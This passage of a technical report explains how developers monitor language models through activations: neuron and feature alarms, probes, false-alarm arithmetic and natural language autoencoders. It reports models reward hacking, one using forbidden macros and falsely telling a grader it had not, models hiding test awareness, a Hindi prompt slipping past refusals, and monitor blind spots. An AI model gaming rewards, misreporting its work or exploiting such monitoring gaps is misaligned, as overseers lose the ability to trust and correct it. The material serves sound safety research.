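The search for preferred inputs is also far too slow to run on live requests. Evolutionary prompt optimisation takes about 200 seconds per neuron, whereas reading a neuron's activation takes almost no extra time, because the model computes it anyway while processing the request. Repeating the search for each request would also be pointless, because a neuron's preferred inputs don't depend on the request. The search can be useful before the monitor starts running, or when someone investigates an alarm.

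### What the names leave out

An analyst can only set alarms on units that someone has named. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) names and describes 1,758 sparse autoencoder features in the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that relate to pornography, politics, violence or terror.

To find candidates, they paired each risky query with a version rewritten to leave out the risky concept. If a feature is active on *C* of the *n* risky queries and *D* of the rewritten ones, then

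$$\text{precision} = \frac{C}{C + D}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{C}{n}.$$

For example, a feature that is active on 40 of 100 risky queries and 10 of the rewritten ones has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4. Weng and colleagues kept the features that scored high enough on both measures and had language models describe them. With the best of three models they tried, the activations predicted from a description had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real ones. That correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in a feature's activation, so many of the descriptions are imprecise.

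The settings of the sparse autoencoder affect which features are available to name. In one layer, Weng and colleagues found 366 safety-related features when the autoencoder used 20 features at a time, 1,160 when it used 200, and none when it used 2,000. The model may still represent a danger even if the catalogue has no feature for it.

In one test, the model was asked 50 times what each of 20 adult websites was for. Three features mostly followed the model's knowledge of these sites, although two of them responded more to the form of the web address than to its meaning. The exception was OnlyFans, which the model confidently classed as an adult site while the three features were barely active. An alarm based on these features would probably have missed it.

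A more serious failure involved a request about selling a child for sex. The model refused in English but gave a harmful answer in Hindi. The three features labelled as sexual exploitation and human trafficking had activations of 0.62, 0.47 and 0.42 in English, and 0, 0.18 and 0.34 in Hindi. With a threshold of 0.4, all three would have raised an alarm in English and none in Hindi.

The alarm would therefore have caught only the prompt that the model refused anyway, and missed the one where it was needed. Weng and colleagues explain that the model did not understand the concepts in Hindi. This is a single pair of prompts, but a monitor that relies on the model's understanding may well fail on the same inputs as the model.

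The catalogue also covers only four subjects. Weng and colleagues suggest extending it to dangers such as privacy leaks and models that copy themselves. The catalogue comes with a tool that shows which named features are active at each token of a query, so it is more useful as a diagnostic aid than as a finished alarm.

Monitoring these features takes more compute than reading neurons, though still not much. The autoencoder turns 2,048 numbers into 20,480 features, which takes about 42 million multiplications per token in each monitored layer, or roughly 1.4 per cent extra per layer for a model with 3 billion parameters. The monitor can't skip the features it doesn't need, because the autoencoder has to compare all the activations to keep only the largest.

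### When harm is rare

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and an alarm catches 90 per cent of them with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. It raises 90 true alarms and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones. At one minute per alarm, a reviewer would need about 168 hours to check all 10,089.

In general, if a share π of requests is harmful, and the alarm catches a share *t* of these with a false positive rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

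$$\frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.009 per cent, or about one harmless request in 11,000, for half the alarms in the example to be real. Catching all 100 harmful requests would add ten true alarms, while halving the false positive rate would remove about 5,000 false ones. Knowing what a unit responds to would therefore save reviewers the most work if it reduced false alarms.

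Llorente-Saguer (2026) reports figures close to those in the example for a trained detector. The detector reads a single direction in a language model's activations, fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. Its average AUC across 12 models was 0.982, where 1 is perfect, but at a false positive rate of 1 per cent it caught 79.7 per cent of harmful requests. With the same traffic as in the example, it would raise about 80 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. The AUC combines results from every possible threshold, but when harm is rare, only very strict thresholds are practical.

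Precision measured on equal numbers of risky and harmless queries can mislead in the same way. The feature with a precision of 0.8 was active on 40 per cent of risky queries and 10 per cent of rewritten ones. At those rates, it would raise 40 true alarms and 99,990 false ones, giving a precision of 0.0004. This estimate of precision is probably too low, because the rewritten queries resemble risky ones more closely than most ordinary requests do.

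Requiring several signs at once can reduce false alarms. GAVEL, a framework from 2026, combines detectors for simple elements, such as making a threat and processing a payment, into rules. If two detectors each independently respond to 1 per cent of harmless requests, both respond to only 0.01 per cent, or about 100 requests in the example. But if each independently catches 90 per cent of harmful requests, both respond to only 81 per cent, so more harmful requests get through. False alarms also fall by less if the detectors tend to make the same mistakes. A news report about extortion may mention both a threat and a payment.

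### Choosing neurons by their meaning

In the second part of their November 2026 study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether knowledge about neurons leads to better alarms. They used neurons from open-weight language models to detect harmful text, without further training or labelled examples.

A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activated each neuron most, automated descriptions, and J-lens readings of what the neuron makes the model more likely to write. The readings help with neurons whose inputs look unrelated, such as the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap described. None of this involved optimising an input, so the results support using knowledge about neurons but provide little evidence about activation maximisation.

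The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search. These are good comparisons because they don't need training on labelled examples either. This suggests that a neuron's activation can reveal something about a text that isn't obvious from its wording. However, classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better than the neurons.

Neurons did relatively better at steering, in which researchers add a neuron's output vector to the model's activations to change its behaviour. Steering with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, so knowing what a neuron does may be more useful for controlling a model than for detecting harmful text.

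An alarm based on named neurons is most attractive when a new danger has appeared and nobody has collected examples of it. This advantage may not last long, because Llorente-Saguer's detector needed only 100 examples of each kind. A developer could have a language model write that many in minutes, although real requests might look different from the generated ones.

A developer can set the threshold approximately without labelled examples. If only 100 in 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a threshold that 1 per cent of requests exceed has a false positive rate of about 1 per cent. But the developer needs examples of harmful requests to measure how many the alarm catches.

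Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to inspect models before use. They compared each neuron in a finetuned model, meaning one that had received further training, with the same neuron in the original. They tried this on three kinds of model with planted faults:

- models with backdoors
- models with emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely
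- models that had picked up a trait through subliminal learning, from another model's apparently unrelated output

The comparison helped identify the neurons behind the trained behaviour and led to methods for finding that behaviour from the weights. This could provide a shortlist of neurons to monitor, but the comparison requires the original model, which a buyer may not have.

Shone and Dunlap used the same approach to examine public models that had undergone "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some seemed to work much like a backdoor. A test of only the models' answers could miss this.

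### Why a trained classifier usually does better

An alarm on one unit is a probe that gives that unit a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0. The best possible probe therefore does at least as well as the best single unit on the examples used to train it.

The extra weights help in the phishing example. Suppose a second neuron responds to teaching materials and has an activation of 5 on the quiz and 0 on the other requests. Subtracting its activation from that of the phishing neuron gives scores of 9, 1, 4 and 1. A threshold of 3 now flags both harmful requests and neither harmless one. An analyst could have made the same combination by hand, but would have had to think of the second neuron, which training can find from the examples.

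The network may also spread information over many units, so one readable neuron may carry only part of the information that an alarm needs. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components, the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. In the image classifier AlexNet, explanations based on principal components were more complete and easier to interpret than those based on neurons. AlexNet dates from 2012, and the result may not hold for newer networks, whose neurons Cammarata considers much clearer.

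The strongest argument for named units is that they might work better on unfamiliar inputs. A probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. If all the harmful examples are long, it may learn to respond to length. A feature that represents harmful intent should not have this problem.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this hope by using sparse autoencoder features to detect harmful intent in prompts. These detectors did worse than ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and partly as a result, the team made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Llorente-Saguer's detector also kept working on three collections of harmful requests it had not been fitted to. Naming the features therefore gave no advantage on unfamiliar prompts, where it had seemed most likely to help.

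### Neurons that make a model safer

Another way to choose neurons is by their effect on the model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared models before and after training to avoid harmful answers. For each neuron, they calculated the typical difference between its activation *a* in one version and its activation *a*′ in the other, over the *T* tokens of the generated answers:

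$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(a_t - a'_t)^2}.$$

If a neuron's activations on three tokens are 1, 2 and 3 before the training and 1, 5 and 3 after it, the score is √(9/3), or about 1.7. Chen and colleagues called the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons "safety neurons". In Llama2-7b, these were about 6 per cent of all neurons.

The neurons clearly affected safety. When the researchers copied their activations from the safety-trained version into the earlier version as it wrote its answers, the earlier version recovered over 90 per cent of the safety-trained version's performance. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons had no such effect.

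Chen and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict whether Llama2-7b's answer to a prompt would be harmful, using activations at the prompt's last token. They trained it on one collection of prompts and tested it on four others. The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions.

| Neurons the classifier reads | 150 neurons | 1,500 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Safety neurons | 77.8 | 79.4 |
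| Random neurons from the same layers | 75.0 | 78.8 |
| Random neurons from the last layer | 75.4 | 78.5 |

All the classifiers did better than always giving the more common answer, which would have been right about 61.5 per cent of the time. With 1,500 neurons, the choice of neurons made little difference. Random neurons from the same layers were slightly better on three of the four test collections, and the safety neurons led overall only because of a 3.4-point advantage on the fourth, HarmBench. The choice mattered more with 150 neurons, again mainly on HarmBench, where the scores were 76.0 and 69.2.

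The neurons that control a behaviour therefore do not necessarily predict it much better than a large random sample of neurons does. Information about whether an answer will be harmful seems to be spread widely enough for such a sample to contain it.

The safety neurons would also have been hard to choose by their labels. Chen and colleagues checked which words the top ones promoted and found no safety-related content. One promoted words related to food, another conjunctions, and a third closing brackets. This check covered only the neurons' direct effect on the next word, and the passages that activate them might be more informative.

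An accuracy of 79.4 per cent is far too low for an alarm meant to detect rare harm. If the classifier made mistakes equally often on harmful and harmless requests, it would raise about 206,000 false alarms per million requests. Chen and colleagues also used a similar classifier as a filter, and the answers it let through were safer on average. Because that average excludes blocked answers, it doesn't show how many harmless requests the filter blocked.

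### Using an optimised input to choose what to watch

The runtime filter in *Neural Cleanse* shows how activation maximisation can contribute to a working alarm. Wang, Yao and colleagues chose which neurons to monitor based on their response to the recovered pattern, so nobody had to recognise the pattern or identify what any neuron represented.

The recovered pattern was useful because it was an example of what the filter should catch. Optimisation may therefore help monitoring most by supplying examples when no real ones exist. A developer could use them to train a probe as well as to choose neurons.

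This works only if the network processes the synthetic example much like a real one. For one backdoor it apparently didn't, and the filter missed more than a quarter of the triggered images. Ordinary feature visualisations could have a similar problem, because most layers of InceptionV1 process them differently from photographs.

Pictures can also help developers find a unit to watch, as DORA's did with the watermark detector in ResNet18. A developer could use this unit as a live alarm for watermarks. But checking that it responds to watermarks had already required photographs with and without them, which are the same labelled examples needed to train a probe.

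### Explaining an alarm

A reviewer may want to know what set off an alarm. If the monitor uses named units, it can display the name and preferred inputs of the unit that triggered it. A probe with thousands of weights has no such simple explanation, so a developer might accept a slightly worse detector based on named units to save reviewers time.

However, preferred inputs describe a unit in general and may not explain why a particular input raised the alarm. If a steam engine weakly activates the Titanic neuron, a reviewer shown passages about the Titanic will look for a ship that isn't there. A unit with several functions causes similar confusion. If a tornado raises the alarm by activating the Colorado neuron studied by Tigges and colleagues, the neuron's preferred inputs might not help the reviewer.

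A newer approach describes the activations that a particular input produces. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a language model. The first turns a list of activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activations.

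The researchers used the method to inspect Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and it helped them find cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. A reviewer could not have learned this from the model's answer, and preferred inputs would have helped only if someone had already found a unit for such beliefs. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, expects such hidden thinking to become a bigger problem, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

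The descriptions can also be wrong. Training rewards reconstruction and does not directly reward truth or clarity, so the two copies could use wording that means something different to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. Producing a description also requires running another model as large as the first, which is easier to justify for a few alarms than for every request.

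### Making inputs to test the monitor

Developers can also use preferred inputs to test an alarm. A model can write such texts from a neuron's description, as in the input-synthesis test by Tigges and colleagues. If one of these texts fails to set off an alarm on that neuron, something is wrong with the software.

This is an easy test, because the text lies far above any reasonable threshold. The difficult cases are harmful requests just below the threshold and harmless ones just above it. To find them, a developer could adapt the search in two ways:

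$$\min_{x\ \text{harmful}} f(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{x\ \text{harmless}} f(x),$$

where *f*(*x*) is the activation that the alarm reads. The first search looks for harmful requests that the alarm misses, such as the note from the IT team. The second looks for false alarms, such as the phishing quiz. Both need a person or another model to judge whether each text is harmful, because without that condition the first search would drift towards library reminders and the second towards phishing emails.

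The same searches work for a probe, with its score in place of the neuron's activation, so a developer can run them without naming a unit. The searches can't measure the false positive rate, because they are designed to find unusual cases. A search might find 50 harmless texts that set off the alarm even if such texts almost never occur in real traffic. Estimating the rate requires a large sample of ordinary requests. To confirm a rate as low as the 0.009 per cent in the earlier example, a developer would need well over 11,000 harmless requests, since 11,000 would produce only about one false alarm.

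## What do monitors of deployed language models read?

In 2026, developers described two ways of reading a language model's activations. A probe scores each token for one property, such as cheating on a task. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns the activations at one token into a short written description. Neither method needs a picture or preferred input for any unit, although one company used preferred inputs to check what its probe had learned.

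A monitor can also read what the model writes, including its chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before an answer. This text becomes less informative as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

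### Scoring every token

One of the simplest ways to build a probe is to compare averages. The developer collects texts that have a property and texts that lack it, records the activations *h* in one layer for each, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}.$$

Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (4, 1) on examples of cheating and (1, 2) on examples of honest work. The direction *d* is then (3, −1), and a token's score is *d* · *h*. The average cheating example scores 11 and the average honest one scores 1, so a threshold of 6 lies halfway between them. A new token with activations (3, 1) scores 8, which is above the threshold.

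A probe adds very little computation. For a layer with 4,096 activations, it needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. A developer can therefore use a probe to score every token of every conversation.

The monitor still has to combine the token scores into one verdict. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens and cheats in 50 of them, and those 50 score 8 while the rest score 0. The average is only 0.04, so a monitor that uses the average misses the cheating. A monitor that uses the highest score catches it, but any single token can then cause a false alarm, so false alarms are more likely in long conversations. Averaging over short stretches of text is a compromise between the two methods.

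### Probes as the first of several checks

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes the system that monitors the company's internal traffic. Its first layer, "Layer 0", consists of activation probes. The layers above it are, in order, a reviewer based on a language model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

An invented example shows why it makes sense to screen conversations first with a probe that uses little compute. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and that the probe flags 95 of these and 1 per cent of the rest. If the reviewer reads only the flagged conversations, it receives 95 harmful and 9,999 harmless ones, about 1 per cent of the traffic. If it then flags 95 per cent of the harmful ones and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. The single monitor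 in the earlier example also raised 90 real alarms, but among more than 10,000 in total.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the probe's. If both mistake discussions of hacking for hacking, more false alarms will survive review. The reviewer also can't catch the five harmful conversations that the probe missed, so the probe needs a low threshold even if that means many false alarms.

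### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means using a shortcut, such as copying a stored answer, to earn a high score without doing what the developer wanted. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50 to 96 per cent of runs, across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three common tests of AI agents.

These rates depend on what counts as hacking. Goodfire describes it as models recognising that they are in an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests or reproducing solutions from memory. Reproducing a solution against instructions is clearly cheating, but a model could recognise an evaluation and still do the work honestly.

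Goodfire's researchers compared average activations on simple, synthetic examples of code and found a direction in activation space that accompanies reward hacking. The word "know" in the title means that this signal is present when a model hacks. Goodfire says the resulting probes detect hacking "quite effectively", generalise well beyond their training data, and catch cases that a language model reading the chain of thought misses. As with Cammarata's essay, the company has a commercial interest in the result.

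The researchers looked for the internet texts that activated the direction most, to check that it represented a real concept and not an accident of the synthetic code. One text described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests but not in ordinary use. Another described a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, but cheated by hiding information in the maps. The same kind of dataset search is used to find the preferred inputs of a single unit.

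The texts support the researchers' interpretation, since they have little in common with the synthetic code except the idea of gaming a measure. But they are about cheating without being cases of it, so a monitor using this direction might raise a false alarm when a model merely reads or writes about cheating. The phishing quiz in the earlier example caused the same problem.

False alarms matter less where hacking is as common as it was in these tests. If half of all runs involve hacking and a probe catches 90 per cent of them with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, about 99 per cent of its alarms are correct. In the earlier example, where only one request in 10,000 was harmful, less than 1 per cent of the alarms from an equally accurate monitor were correct. A probe could therefore work well for monitoring training runs and still overwhelm the people who review customers' conversations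 with false alarms.

Goodfire proposes using the probes during training to pause runs in which a model is hacking and to find broken or impossible tasks, which encourage hacking. It argues that using a second language model to judge every output would be too slow and expensive. To illustrate the scale, it cites an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts.

### Turning activations into text and back

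A probe answers only the question its training examples pose. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues has no fixed question. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations *h* from one layer at one token and writes a description *z*. The reconstructor, which is cut off after the same layer, reads only the description and tries to produce *h* again. Training repeats these steps:

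1. Run the original model on some text and record *h* at one token.
2. Have the verbaliser write a description *z*.
3. Have the reconstructor turn *z* into a new list of activations, $\hat{h}$.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the squared distance between *h* and $\hat{h}$, and reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small distance.

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained,

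$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction gives 1.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received activations in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model might be attending to in a text. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. Even at 0.8, the descriptions miss a fifth of the variance, which could include something that matters for safety.

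Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the two copies had developed a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling the points in them. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information lay in the ordinary meaning of the words. Some early runs without the initial training on summaries had produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

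The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description at one token, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random list of numbers instead. This suggests the description had captured something the model used. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

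### Errors in the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in five settings where they could predict what the activations should contain. Accuracy rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. For Opus 4.6, it rose from 83 to 86 per cent on one classification task.

The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model has just read, and further training did not make these less common. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, a description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text.

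Most of the errors are related to the text's real subject. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Statements about a text's general theme were true more often than statements about names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were true more often than isolated ones. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and give little weight to single details.

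A reader can catch a false quotation by checking the text, but has no similar way to check a statement about what the model was planning. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might infer something plausible that the activations don't contain. A probe is less likely to do this because it only computes a weighted sum of the activations.

Some information may also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger even when other techniques can detect it. They don't know how much this limits their method.

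### What the descriptions revealed in audits

The most convincing result came from an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation, it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. But the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne". Across five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions named the language well before the model used it and almost never named other foreign languages.

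The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data, so the evidence doesn't depend on the descriptions being accurate.

Another case resembles Goodfire's subject. During training, Claude Mythos Preview received a coding task that prohibited macros, which are short commands that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line saying it had not. According to the descriptions, the model was considering how a grader would see the work and treated the line as a way to mislead the grader. The model's written output did not mention this.

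Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a controlled test with a planted motive. For earlier research on auditing, Marks and colleagues had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The errors came from an invented academic paper and included a preference for recipes with chocolate. The auditor, an AI agent, had to discover both the odd behaviours and the motive behind them.

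Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the model's training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time when they could use the descriptions. Without the descriptions, they succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools, including a sparse autoencoder.

The result also depended on the layer the descriptions came from. Descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the model revealed the motive, while those from about two thirds of the way through often mentioned individual preferences, such as the one for chocolate, but not the motive that linked them. A developer who monitors only one layer could therefore miss a fact that another layer would reveal, and may not know in advance which layer to choose.

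### Signs of test awareness

Developers test whether a model behaves dangerously by placing it in simulated situations. The results are less informative if the model recognises the simulation, because it might behave differently in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this by describing the activations at 50 random tokens of each response. An automated grader checked whether each description referred to a test, and they counted a response if at least one did. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions. The table shows results for Opus 4.6.

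| Transcripts | Share with signs of test awareness (%) |
|---|---|
| Coding problems from SWE-bench Verified | 26 |
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16 |
| Internal conversations with Claude Code, a programming tool | 4 |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | under 1 |

In the test for destructive actions, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The share exceeded 5 per cent in ten of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model's own text never mentioned a test.

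Nobody can check these figures against what the model "believed", so the researchers changed the conditions to see whether the figures moved as expected. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations they tried, though several of the differences could be due to chance. Strengthening the model's internal signal for being tested raised the share, and weakening the signal lowered it.

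The 4 per cent for Claude Code is two conversations out of 50, both about designing evaluations. These are probably false positives for a monitor of test awareness. They have the same cause as the likely false alarms from Goodfire's direction. The description identifies a subject in the model's activations but doesn't show whether the model applies it to its own situation.

Reading only 50 tokens can also miss signs that are there. If 1 per cent of a response's tokens carry a sign of test awareness, the chance that a random sample of 50 includes at least one is

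$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39.$$

Sampling may partly explain why, in a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed awareness of being tested less often than the model's own text did. But it doesn't explain everything, because even the descriptions at tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

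### Reading the present input

Activation maximisation searches for the input that most strongly activates a chosen unit *f*, $\arg\max_x f(x)$, which stays the same until someone changes the model's weights. A monitor takes an input *x* that a user has just sent and computes something from the activations *h*(*x*), such as a score *d* · *h*(*x*) or a written description, and this output changes with every token.

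The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap studied responds to both passwords and the fourth Gospel, so even a reviewer with a complete list of its preferred inputs would be unsure which one had activated it. A description based on the whole layer can use the other units, some of which probably respond to only one of the two subjects.

A natural language autoencoder doesn't show which part of the activations led to a description. A developer may learn from it that a model's activations represent a grader, but not which unit to watch or switch off. Studying individual units can identify something to watch or switch off, and so can a probe, because its direction is explicit.

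The tools also differ in how much computation they need. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so describing every token of a 1,000-token answer would take about 500,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe more than about 10,000 tokens of one transcript.

The J-lens, which estimates the words that a pattern of activations makes a model more likely to produce, takes much less computation to use. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that their improved version, the J++ lens, recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. To build it, they sort activations into clusters, fit a separate estimate to each, and combine the estimates using learned weights that mostly discard the poor ones. This produces a single table of numbers for each layer, and applying the lens only requires multiplying the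 activations by that table. The lens gives a list of words instead of an explanation, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey present it as preliminary research, not as a live monitor.

### Evidence from real use

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that read activations is becoming more urgent because models are doing more reasoning that they don't write down. Anthropic considers natural language autoencoders too expensive for large-scale monitoring of a model in training. Its researchers also try to confirm what the autoencoders' descriptions suggest with independent methods before fully trusting it, which is sensible because the autoencoders sometimes invent details.

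The main long-term aim of Lindsey's team used to be to break models down into interpretable components and explain how they work together. Visualising units is part of this kind of research. The team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, including monitors that read activations and investigations of real incidents. In some of these incidents, AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why the model had made those decisions.

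Most of the published figures come from tests. Goodfire measured hacking on benchmarks, the auditors investigated a model with a planted motive, and the language and macro cases came from models still in training. The clearest figure from public use is the share of under 1 per cent on claude.ai, drawn from conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to use for training. It shows that the descriptions rarely refer to tests in ordinary conversations, but it doesn't measure how well they detect harmful behaviour. OpenAI evaluates its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic.

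Developers can measure false alarms more easily than missed cases in live traffic. They can estimate the share of false alarms by having people check a sample of flagged conversations, but to find missed cases they would have to read unflagged ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 90 per cent of these, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 unflagged conversations to find one missed case. Developers therefore have to estimate detection rates mainly from planted or simulated cases, which may be easier to detect than real ones.
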